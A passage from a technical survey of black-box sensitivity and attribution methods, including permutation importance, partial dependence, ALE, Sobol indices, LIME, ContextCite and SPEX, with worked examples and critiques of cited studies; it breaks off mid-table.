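That conclusion is too strong, because some replacements change the meaning more than others. A synonym for "governed" leaves the contract almost unchanged, but the nearest neighbour of "California" may be another state with different laws. The paper's definition of sensitivity divides the effect by the size of the replacement, but its algorithm skips this step, so names, places and numbers may seem more influential simply because they have no close synonyms.

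In a medical example about a 45-year-old man with signs of heart failure, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable. It could also mean the samples were too small to detect an effect.

Rauba and colleagues also tried three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings, which gave similar rankings, and found that results became steadier with more samples. Rankings of the same words differed greatly between language models, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.44, and only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute this to real differences between models, but sampling noise would also lower the correlations. Comparing two runs on the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

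The paper doesn't compare DBSA with other methods on a benchmark, on the grounds that the task is new. Its evidence shows that DBSA runs and gives plausible pictures, but not that it finds influential words better than simpler methods.

### Testing every token

A result is usually called significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which happens about 5% of the time for a token with no effect. A tool that tests 20 such tokens will, on average, label one of them significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, and it rises to 95% with a separate test for each of 60 neighbours.

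The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It lowers the threshold to 0.0025 for 20 tests and about 0.0008 for 60. A lower threshold requires more random splits. In their paper on hypothesis testing, Rauba and colleagues compute the p-value as (1 + c) / (1 + B), where B is the number of random splits and c is how many of them match or exceed the real distance. This prevents a p-value of zero, which would overstate the evidence. With 500 splits, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no result could pass the threshold for 60 tests. At least 1,199 splits are necessary. The extra splits need no new queries because they reuse the same answers. However, a stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect, and only more samples, which require more queries, can make up for that.

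The same paper shows why both the correction and the test matter. Rauba and colleagues added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" to a healthcare question and tested eight roles on nine models. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers alone and the other four, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. For GPT-4, no medical role had a significant effect, but two of the other four did. Even the medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, against 0.32 for the comedian, so an effect size means little until a test shows how large it would be by chance. (This study measured effects with a different distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

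The seven smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Llama 3.1 8B behaved as expected, with significant changes for three non-medical roles and no medical ones. Gemma 2 9B did the reverse, with significant changes for three medical roles and no non-medical ones. Two models showed no significant change for any role. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust than larger ones. Of all 72 tests, 18 were significant at the 0.05 level, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Most of these effects are therefore probably real, but the evidence for any particular combination of role and model is weak. Only two tests had p-values below 0.001, so at most two would survive a Bonferroni correction for 72 tests.

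The test can detect only differences that the embeddings capture, and Rauba and colleagues found that both effect sizes and p-values varied with the embedding model.

### Other text-only methods

gSMILE, which Dehghani (2025) introduced in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, removes words from a prompt and compares each new answer with the original one. Its score is the Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text would have to travel in embedding space to match the words of the other. It then fits a linear surrogate to the scores, as LIME does.

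Dehghani chose this distance because the surrogate explained 71% of the variation in the scores, compared with 40% with cosine distance. But changing the score also changes what the surrogate has to predict, so a better fit doesn't show that the score is better. The fit also fell from 71% to 34% when Dehghani doubled the number of changed prompts from 32 to 64.

Dehghani also added three asterisks to the end of ten prompts and measured the overlap between the attributions before and after, where 1 means complete agreement. The overlap was 0.62 for an OpenAI model, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. Because the test used only one answer per prompt, it can't distinguish the effect of the asterisks from that of sampling.

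*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, from August 2026, presents ESCI, a method that needs no new queries to the language model for each explanation. ESCI first collects many prompts and answers from the model. It then trains a neural network to give a low number, the energy, to prompts and answers that belong together, and a high number to mismatched ones. This energy is unrelated to the energy distance. A second network learns to pick a few prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the answer and to leave behind sentences that don't. Training takes 20,000 queries.

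The researchers tested ESCI on biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. The model wrote one biography from only the selected facts and another from only the rest, and the researchers measured how much better the first preserved the chosen sentence. They compared ESCI with a text-only version of LIME, a simple search for matching words, and random selection.

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
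|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI beats random selection on every score but does not beat LIME on any. It beats word matching on entailment, the researchers' main measure, which checks whether the new text still supports the chosen sentence. It loses heavily to word matching on the other two scores, where word matching has an advantage because the biographies often repeat the facts word for word.

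ESCI also learns which sentences tend to go together, without changing the prompt it is explaining, so it could select a sentence that is on topic but that the model did not use. The researchers tested for this with 500 cases, each containing one relevant sentence and one that only shared its topic. The energy network ranked the relevant sentence above the other in 95% of them. Because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the cases, the result shows that the network can recognise relevance, but not that it can identify which sentences the explained model used.

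## Measuring sensitivity over a whole dataset

Global methods query the model on many rows and summarize the outputs as one score or curve per feature. They work best on tables because each column means the same thing in every row, whereas the third word can play a different role in each prompt. Below, n is the number of rows in the dataset and d is the number of features.

### Permutation importance

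Breiman's method shuffles one column and measures how much the error rises. One shuffle can give an unusual result, so SLDS LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides, averages over m shuffles:

importance of feature j = (1/m) Σ (error with column j shuffled − original error)

This takes n queries for the original error and another n for each shuffle of each column, or n(1 + md) in total.

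In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) remove the randomness of shuffling by giving every row the feature value of every other row in turn. That takes n(n − 1) queries per feature, almost a million for 1,000 rows. Their faster version splits the data in half and swaps the column between the halves, which takes only n queries. They also divide the new error by the original error instead of subtracting. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if the model treats a feature as raising the outcome when the feature lowers it.

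A column's score applies to one model, and an equally accurate model can give the same column a very different score. Suppose two columns hold identical values with a variance of 1, and the outcome equals that value. A model that uses only the first column predicts perfectly, and so does a model that averages the two. Shuffling the first column raises the mean squared error by 2 for the first model but only by 0.5 for the second.

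Fisher and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a chosen type that predict about equally well. They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't query COMPAS, so they fitted flexible models to its published scores for Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. Outsiders can't check that assumption.

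### Partial dependence and individual curves

An importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence curve does. The software sets feature j to a value a in every row, leaves the other features alone, queries the model and averages the outputs:

PD_j(a) = (1/n) Σ f(a, other features of row i)

It repeats this for K values of a, so each curve takes K × n queries.

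The average can hide an effect completely. Suppose f = x1·x2, where x2 is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, whatever the value of x1. Increasing x1 by a fixed amount then raises the output in half of the rows and lowers it equally in the other half, so the average change is zero.

| Value of x1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for rows with x2 = +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output for rows with x2 = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
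| Average (partial dependence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial dependence of x1 is flat, although changing x1 changes the output in every row. Plotting a separate curve for each row shows these effects, because half of the curves slope up and half slope down. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these plots as individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. ICE curves need no extra queries, since partial dependence is their average.

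Goldstein and colleagues produced the same problem with a trained model. They trained boosted trees, which sum the predictions of many small decision trees, on 1,000 simulated cases. The outcome rose with one feature when a second feature was positive and fell at the same rate when the second was negative. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, while the individual curves split into a rising group and a falling one.

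Goldstein and colleagues also examined a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. On average, the age of the homes hardly affected the predicted price. But the prediction rose with age for some neighbourhoods and fell for others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. When they coloured each neighbourhood's curve by the number of rooms, predictions tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms and fall where they had fewer.

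Individual curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the feature's minimum, so all the curves start at zero. If the centred curves coincide, the feature does not interact with other features in the model, which a partial dependence curve alone cannot show.

### Accumulated local effects

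Permutation importance and partial dependence both query the model on unrealistic combinations of values when features are correlated. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), which largely avoid this problem by changing the value of the feature being studied only slightly in each row.

1. The software divides the feature's range into K intervals that hold about the same number of rows.
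2. For each row, it queries the model twice, with the feature set to the lower and then the upper edge of the row's interval, and subtracts the first output from the second.
3. It averages these differences within each interval.
4. It adds up the averages from left to right and shifts the finished curve so that its mean is zero.

In a formula, where z_k is the upper edge of interval k and n_k is the number of rows in it, the curve up to the end of interval K′ is

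ALE_j = Σ_{k=1}^{K′} (1/n_k) Σ_{rows in k} [f(z_k, others) − f(z_{k−1}, others)] − constant

The subtraction also cancels the effects of correlated features. If f = x1 + x2² and the two features rise together, each difference for x1 is (z_k + x2²) − (z_{k−1} + x2²) = z_k − z_{k−1}, which doesn't contain x2. Rows with higher x1 also tend to have higher x2, so averaging the outputs of rows with similar x1 values would mix in the effect of x2.

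Apley tested this function on 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal line. A decision tree with 100 leaves learned it well near the points but not in the empty corners. The tree's partial dependence curves were badly wrong at small values of both features, while its ALE curves were close to the true effects. Apley then added noise and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were useless.

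ALE also needs fewer queries than partial dependence. An ALE curve takes two queries per row of data, however many intervals there are. For the 30,162 people in a census dataset that Apley used, that is about 60,000 queries, compared with 1.5 million for a partial dependence curve with 50 values.

But an ALE curve is also an average, so it too is flat for the x1·x2 example in the table. ALE and partial dependence give different curves if x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation ρ ≠ 0. The slope of f in x1 is x2, which averages ρz among rows where x1 = z. Adding up these average slopes gives an ALE curve of ρ(x1² − 1)/2, while partial dependence remains zero. (Apley's formula omits the division by 2.) Apley doesn't consider either curve clearly more meaningful, and warns against interpreting a single feature's effect in isolation when interactions are strong.

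### Morris screening

Morris screening is a cheap way to find features that hardly matter. It estimates the effect of a step of size Δ in one feature:

elementary effect of j = [f(x with x_j + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The software queries the model at a random starting point, then changes every feature in turn, keeping each change and querying the model again after it. With d features, this path takes d + 1 queries and gives one elementary effect per feature. The software repeats the process from r starting points, typically 5 to 15, for a total of r(d + 1) queries.

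The original method averages the elementary effects with their signs, so positive and negative effects can cancel. In the x1·x2 example, the effects of x1 are +1 and −1, which average to zero. Later versions average the absolute values of the effects, which gives 1. They also report the standard deviation of the signed effects, which is 1 here if the two signs occur equally often. A large standard deviation shows that a feature's effect varies across the input space. The cause may be a curved response or an interaction, and Morris screening can't distinguish between them.

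### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the output's variance comes from each feature. For an output y, each feature gets two:

- first-order index: S_j = Var(E[y | x_j]) / Var(y)
- total index: T_j = E[Var(y | all features except x_j)] / Var(y)

The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if an analyst fixed x_j. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst fixed every other feature. Both definitions assume the features are independent.

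Take y = 2x1 + x2·x3, where all three features are independent and standard normal. The variance of 2x1 is 4 and the variance of x2·x3 is 1. The two terms are uncorrelated, so Var(y) = 5.

The conditional average E[y | x1] is 2x1, which has a variance of 4, so S1 = 4/5 = 0.8. Fixing x2 and x3 also leaves a variance of 4, so T1 is also 0.8.

The conditional average is zero for every value of x2, because x3 is positive as often as it is negative, so S2 = 0. But changing x2 while x1 and x3 are fixed still changes the output, with a variance of x3². This averages 1, so T2 = 1/5 = 0.2. The same argument gives S3 = 0 and T3 = 0.2.

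| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gap between a feature's total and first-order indices is the share of the variance that comes from its interactions with other features. It is zero for x1, which acts alone, and equals the total index for x2 and x3, which affect the output only through their interaction. The total indices sum to 1.2 because that interaction is counted for both x2 and x3. A developer who held x2 constant because its first-order index is zero would lose a fifth of the variance. Holding a feature constant is justified only when its total index is near zero. A second-order index, calculated for a pair of features, shows whether those two interact, which the gap does not.

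When features are independent, E[y | x_j] is the partial dependence curve. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) therefore estimates the first-order index by dividing the variance of that curve by the variance of the model's predictions, so a flat curve gives an index of zero.

Permutation importance corresponds to the total index, T_j, instead. If a model predicts y perfectly, shuffling feature j raises the mean squared error by 2 × T_j × Var(y). In the example, the increase is 8 for x1 and 2 for each of x2 and x3. Shuffling therefore detects x2 and x3, although their partial dependence curves are flat.

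For most models, software has to estimate the indices by sampling. Vannucci describes a widely used design:

1. Draw two random tables, A and B, with N rows each.
2. For each feature j, make a copy of A and replace column j with column j of B. Call it A_j.
3. Query the model on every row of A, B and the d copies, which takes N(d + 2) queries.
4. Compare the outputs row by row:

T_j ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(A_j)]² / Var(y)

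S_j ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ [f(B) − f(A_j)]² / Var(y)

Matching rows of A and A_j differ only in feature j, so the difference between their outputs includes every effect of that feature. Matching rows of B and A_j have only feature j in common, so the difference between their outputs measures how much variance remains once feature j is fixed.

Indices calculated from a trained model may differ from those of the process the model approximates. Vannucci trained three kinds of model on 1,000 cases from a benchmark function with known indices and repeated the experiment 500 times. The first feature's true first-order index was 0.314. The average estimate was 0.324 with neural networks and 0.335 with boosted trees, but 0.432 with random forests.

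### Costs and choices

The table compares the methods for a model with ten features. It assumes 1,000 rows of data, five shuffles per column, 50 values per partial dependence curve, ten Morris starting points and N = 1,000 for the Sobol design.

| Method | Queries | With ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | n(1 + md) | 51,000 |
| Partial dependence with individual curves | K × n × d | 500,000 |
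| Accumulated local effects | 2nd | 20,000 |
| Morris screening | r(d + 1) | 110 |
| Sobol, first-order and total | N(d + 2) | 12,000 |

These differences hardly matter for a small model that can score a whole table at once. But for a model that takes one second per query, Morris screening would take under two minutes, the Sobol design just over three hours, and the partial dependence curves almost six days.

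Permutation importance is the right choice for a developer who has correct answers and wants to know which columns the model's accuracy depends on. Curves are better for checking a specific expectation, such as that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. Partial dependence with individual curves suits roughly independent features, and ALE is safer when features are correlated. Sobol indices are worth the extra computation when the developer needs to know how much of the output's variation comes from interactions.

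Morris screening is a sensible first step when a model has many features or is slow to query. The developer can then calculate Sobol indices for the features that remain. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) applied both methods to two models that find names in user-written text, using SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, to test which structural features of the data affected performance most. The methods gave highly consistent results.

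### Applications to trained models

*Interpretable machine learning of halo gas density profiles* (Sorini, Bose and colleagues, 2025) uses Sobol indices to explain random forests that predict how gas is distributed around galaxies. The forests' six features were the mass of the surrounding halo, which is mostly dark matter, and five properties of its central galaxy. Sorini and colleagues trained the forests on three sets of cosmological simulations, each at four points in cosmic time. They used SALib with N = 2¹⁴ = 16,384 and also calculated second-order indices, so the design needed 2N(d + 1) = 229,376 samples.

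The galaxy's gas mass was the most important feature in almost every case. Its first-order and total indices were usually about equal, so its effect depended little on other features. Halo mass generally came second, with a clear gap between its two indices. The rate at which the central black hole absorbed matter had no significant effect in any simulation. The researchers treated a feature as insignificant if its effect was smaller than the forest's typical error, a check other developers could easily adopt.

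The gap for halo mass measures interactions inside the forest. Some of these may come from combinations of feature values absent from its training data, such as a very massive halo around a tiny galaxy. Sorini and colleagues attribute the gap to correlations between halo mass and the galaxy's properties, but they sampled each feature independently, so the inputs they tested were uncorrelated.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing one column at a time is enough. The deep-learning models in the study use several linked tables to make predictions, such as whether a clinical trial will succeed. The four databases had between 21 and 140 columns, and each had one classification task and one regression task (predicting a number). The researchers replaced every value in a column with the column's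 average or most common value, then measured the mean absolute change in the predictions. Unlike permutation importance, this method doesn't require the correct answers.

On the regression tasks, the resulting rankings agreed closely with those from two methods of estimating Shapley values, which test many combinations of columns. They agreed less closely on the classification tasks. The simple method was a median of 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP, which tested 3,000 combinations and was the quicker of the two Shapley methods. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues conclude that the simple method can often replace Shapley values. That is reasonable for a first look at a regression model, but all three methods used the same replacement values, so they could agree and share the same errors.

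### When features are dependent

Correlation breaks the arithmetic of Sobol indices. For the earlier model f = x1, which ignores x2 although the two features have a correlation of 0.8, applying the definitions to the correlated data gives these values:

| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| x2 | 0.64 | 0 |

As with conditional replacement, x2 gets credit for the information it carries about x1. The total index of x1 is only 0.36 because knowing x2 removes much of the uncertainty about x1. The total indices are now smaller than the first-order ones, so the gap between them no longer measures interactions.

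The standard design samples every feature independently, so x2 would get a score of zero, as it did under marginal replacement. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that marginal and conditional importance scores often differ drastically when features are highly correlated and proposes scores based on ALE instead.

Vannucci's estimator also still works on correlated data, but it no longer measures a share of the variance in Sobol's sense. In one simulation, two features affected the outcome only by influencing two others. The estimator gave the indirect features values near zero and the direct ones about 0.5 each. These values help identify which features the model uses, but not what would happen if an indirect cause changed.

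Grouping correlated features can help, because Sobol indices can treat several features as one. If the groups are independent of each other, the shares of variance add up to 100% again. However, the indices no longer separate the effects of features within a group.

### When there are thousands of features

With 5,000 features, a Sobol design with N = 1,000 takes about five million queries, and Morris screening with ten starting points takes about 50,000. Even with enough computing power to run the Sobol design, the indices may be too small to estimate. If 5,000 features contribute equally, each has an index of 0.0002, which 1,000 samples can't reliably distinguish from zero. Grouping features reduces the number of queries and the number of tiny indices.

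Developers with white-box access have another option, because a neural network can return the gradient for every feature in a single backward pass. Derivative-based measures average the squared gradients over many inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes them as a scalable alternative that gives an upper bound on the total Sobol index. For independent standard normal features, the bound is

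T_j ≤ E[(∂y/∂x_j)²] / Var(y)

In the earlier example, the gradient for x1 is always 2, so the bound is 4/5 = 0.8. The gradient for x2 is x3, so the bound is 1/5 = 0.2. Both bounds equal the total indices because y is linear in each feature. In general, the bound can be much higher than the index, so a high bound doesn't prove that a feature matters, although a low one is enough to rule it out. The method requires a smooth model, so it doesn't work for decision trees.

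## Explaining one output with a fitted simple model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single output. It can help show what lowered one applicant's score, which an average over thousands of applications can't do. LIME queries the model on many masked copies of the input and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of the features, so its weights can serve as attributions.

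### How LIME works

Suppose a classifier rates a 20-word film review as positive, and a user wants to know which words mattered.

1. LIME samples masks. In the original version, Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of words to keep at random, and then the words themselves.
2. It queries the classifier on each masked review and records the probability of "positive".
3. It gives each mask a weight that shrinks with its distance from the full review.
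4. It selects at most K words with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero.
5. It fits the coefficients of the selected words by weighted least squares.

In a formula, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z′ is a mask, z is the masked input and f(z) is the model's output. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input and σ is the kernel width. A small σ concentrates the fit on inputs with little masked. The last term, Ω(g), is zero if the surrogate uses K features or fewer and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, so LIME uses LASSO to approximate the choice.

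Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by an image classifier took about ten minutes.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy figure did not show that the classifier relied on them.

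Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. Scores for separate patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model responds to the colour of the whole image. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well.

### Fitting the loan scorer

The loan scorer has only eight possible masks, so software can query them all without sampling. With equal weights, least squares gives

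fitted score = 12 + 46·I + 20·D + 6·P

where each letter is 1 if the software keeps the feature and 0 if it removes it. Each coefficient is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. For income, that is (50 + 80 + 62 + 92)/4 − (20 + 30 + 20 + 30)/4 = 71 − 25 = 46.

| Features kept | none | I | D | P | ID | IP | DP | IDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 62 | 30 | 92 |
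| Fitted score | 12 | 58 | 32 | 18 | 78 | 64 | 38 | 84 |

The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces. Here it is 1 − 272/5,376, or about 0.95. But the surrogate predicts a score of 84 for the full application, and the real score is 92.

The missing 8 points come from interactions. Income and debt record add 20 points more together than they do separately, and for income and postcode the extra is 12 points. A weighted sum has no term for these extra points, so least squares spreads them over all eight masks. The simple model's predictions are then too high for some masks and too low for others, including the one the applicant cares about. A high R-squared therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate fit at the input being explained.

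### Kernel width and sample count

Giving more weight to masks near the full application reduces that error but changes the explanation. In the middle row of the table below, a mask's weight falls by a factor of four for each feature removed. This corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.85 if D is the Euclidean distance between masks.

| Weighting | Income | Debt record | Postcode | Fitted score for the applicant |
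|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks equal | 46 | 20 | 6 | 84 |
| Divided by 4 per removed feature | 55.6 | 26 | 9.6 | 90.7 |
| Extremely narrow kernel | 62 | 30 | 12 | 92 |

The last row shows the effect of removing each feature on its own from the full application. As the kernel narrows, LIME's coefficients approach these effects, which four queries would measure directly.

With more features, a narrow kernel also wastes most of the queries. Suppose the software flips a coin for each word of the 20-word review to decide whether to remove it. A typical mask removes ten words, so the middle weighting would multiply its weight by 1/4¹⁰, less than one millionth. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 5,000 such queries carry about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones, which is too few to estimate 20 coefficients. *GLIME* (2023) attributes LIME's instability to small kernel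 widths, which produce tiny weights and make the estimates converge very slowly.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. *S-LIME* (2021) tested this by explaining one prediction on breast cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 new samples each time. LIME listed its top five features each time, but only three appeared consistently. LASSO makes the problem worse, because a small change in the samples can decide which of two similar features it keeps. *S-LIME* therefore keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable.

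Taking more samples doesn't show which kernel width is right. The loan example has no sampling noise, but the coefficient for income still ranges from 46 to 62 depending on the width. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening the kernel makes repeated explanations more alike but lowers the fit, and proposed choosing a width that balances the two. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) found no stated reason for the width of 0.75 in LIME's code for tables. When Gaudel et al. reduced it to 0.1, every coefficient became zero. On the data they tested, the surrogate never explained more than 60% of the variation in the model's outputs.

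*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for setting the width on real data, and *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. A developer can at least repeat an explanation with new samples and several widths, and discard any ranking that changes.

### ContextCite

Chatbots often answer from documents in their prompts, and users may want to know which sentences led to a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME's approach to this question. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

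1. It splits the documents into sentences and draws random masks, with every subset equally likely.
2. It deletes the masked sentences and measures the probability that the model would still write the original statement.
3. It converts each probability to a logit, because a weighted sum can exceed 1 and a probability can't.
4. It fits a weighted sum with LASSO and uses the coefficients as attributions.

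LASSO reduces the number of queries the method needs. Removing one sentence at a time from a 98-sentence prompt takes 98 queries, but in one example ContextCite needed only 32. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but LASSO can approximate them if most of the true values are near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences matter, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability at least twofold.

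Random masks also help when information is redundant, as with the two sentences that give the meeting date. Some masks remove both sentences, so each can receive a positive score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. The models answered questions about Wikipedia articles, answered questions that require several documents, and summarized news. The researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the probability of the original statement fell. They also checked how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat both removing one sentence at a time and using scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. The attention scores came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

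They also applied the scores to three tasks. Llama was better at judging the accuracy of its own answers, and at answering questions, when it was given only the top-ranked sentences from the prompt. In tests where a document contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. However, every prompt has a top-ranked sentence, so someone still has to read that sentence to find out whether there was an attack.

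*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested ContextCite on a harder task, telling whether a model took a claim from the passage it cited or already knew it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With 64 queries per claim, ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.541 on the same claims, and between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. The paper's explanation is that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, so it doesn't show which answer the model would choose without the passage. ContextCite can therefore predict the effects of deletions well but still fail to identify where a claim came from.

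ContextCite also needs output probabilities, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) had to run it on a local server. And 64 queries can take a lot of compute. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of statements in long conversations with AI agents, points out that each query processes the whole conversation, while scoring by attention takes a single pass.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the prompt interact. Their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token, with a proven limit on the error. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly when tokens are partly suppressed, and the algorithm needs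 gradients, so it doesn't work with black-box access.

### Focus-LIME

ContextCite usually scores sentences, but a lawyer checking a 6,000-word contract may want to know which words determined the answer. LIME can't estimate 6,000 coefficients, one per word, from 1,000 queries, so its scores spread thinly over thousands of irrelevant words. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this attribution dilution in *Focus-LIME*.

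Focus-LIME uses a second, cheaper language model, the proxy, to narrow down which part of a document to test on the target model. It applies LIME to the proxy's answers, scoring first the paragraphs and then the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs, until the remaining text is short enough. It then queries the target model, removing words only from that text and leaving the rest of the document in place. The final scores therefore describe the target model, but they cover only the text selected using the proxy.

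Liu and colleagues tested this on yes/no questions about legal contracts (the CUAD dataset) and scientific papers (Qasper). They removed the top-ranked words and measured the fall in the probability of the original answer, averaged over removals of 1 to 100 words. These are the results for GPT-4o, with Qwen3-30B as the proxy:

| Method | Contracts | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 queries | 0 | 0 |
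| LIME on the proxy alone, 10,000 queries | 0 | 0 |
| Focus-LIME | 0.481 | 0.287 |
| Focus-LIME without the proxy | 0.489 | 0.291 |

Narrowing the text clearly helps. The proxy only saves money, since the version without it does equally well. That version presumably uses GPT-4o to narrow the text. The paper also describes it as skipping the narrowing, but that would make it ordinary LIME, which should score zero. Liu and colleagues report that the proxy greatly reduces the number of queries to the target model, but they give no count. They also don't compare Focus-LIME with MExGen, which narrows a document in a similar way.

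On the contracts, the researchers compared the top-ranked words with passages that lawyers had marked as evidence. Focus-LIME found 91% of the marked words when it selected twice as many words as the lawyers had marked, and 65% when it selected one and a half times as many.

The method depends on the proxy selecting the right passages. If the proxy leaves out a sentence that the target model relies on, the queries to the target model never test that sentence. Redundancy causes a subtler error. If the proxy selects only one of the two sentences with the meeting date, the other stays in the prompt for every query, and removing the selected one has no effect.

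### Adding interactions to the surrogate

All these surrogates are weighted sums, so they share the weakness that cost the loan applicant 8 points. The remedy is to add terms for combinations of features. One convenient way to write them is the Fourier form, which can represent any value function exactly:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

The sum runs over every set of features T, and |S∩T| is the number of features in T that the software keeps. A coefficient F(T) counts with a plus sign if that number is even and a minus sign if it is odd. The coefficients come from the same formula in reverse:

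F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| v(S)

For the loan scorer, they are:

| Set T | none | I | D | P | ID | IP | DP | IDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(T) | 48 | −23 | −10 | −3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The constant, 48, is the average of the eight scores. Keeping all three features reverses the signs of the single-feature terms but not those of the pair terms, so the score is 48 + 23 + 10 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 92. The linear fit, which lacks the two pair terms, predicts 84.

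The linear coefficients can also be calculated from the table. When the software keeps a feature instead of removing it, the feature's own term changes from F to −F, so its coefficient is −2F. This gives coefficients of 46, 20 and 6. These are Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all sets of the other features and, unlike Shapley values, weight every set equally.

Excluding the constant, the squared coefficients sum to the variance of the scores, 529 + 100 + 9 + 25 + 9 = 672. The pairs contribute 34 of this, or 5%, which is the variance the linear fit left unexplained.

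### SPEX

The Fourier form has 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to calculate for a long prompt. Even a 100-word prompt has about 79 million sets of five words or fewer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that most of these involve few features. This property, called sparsity, lets SPEX measure sums of many coefficients at once and then work out which ones account for each sum.

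For example, suppose the software always keeps or removes the loan scorer's debt record and postcode inputs together. Only four masks remain (none, I, DP and IDP), with scores of 20, 50, 30 and 92. Applying the Fourier formula to these scores gives four numbers, each the sum of two of the original coefficients. The software then repeats the queries, keeping postcode where it had removed it and vice versa. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes postcode.

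| Coefficients in the sum | First four queries | With postcode flipped |
|---|---|---|
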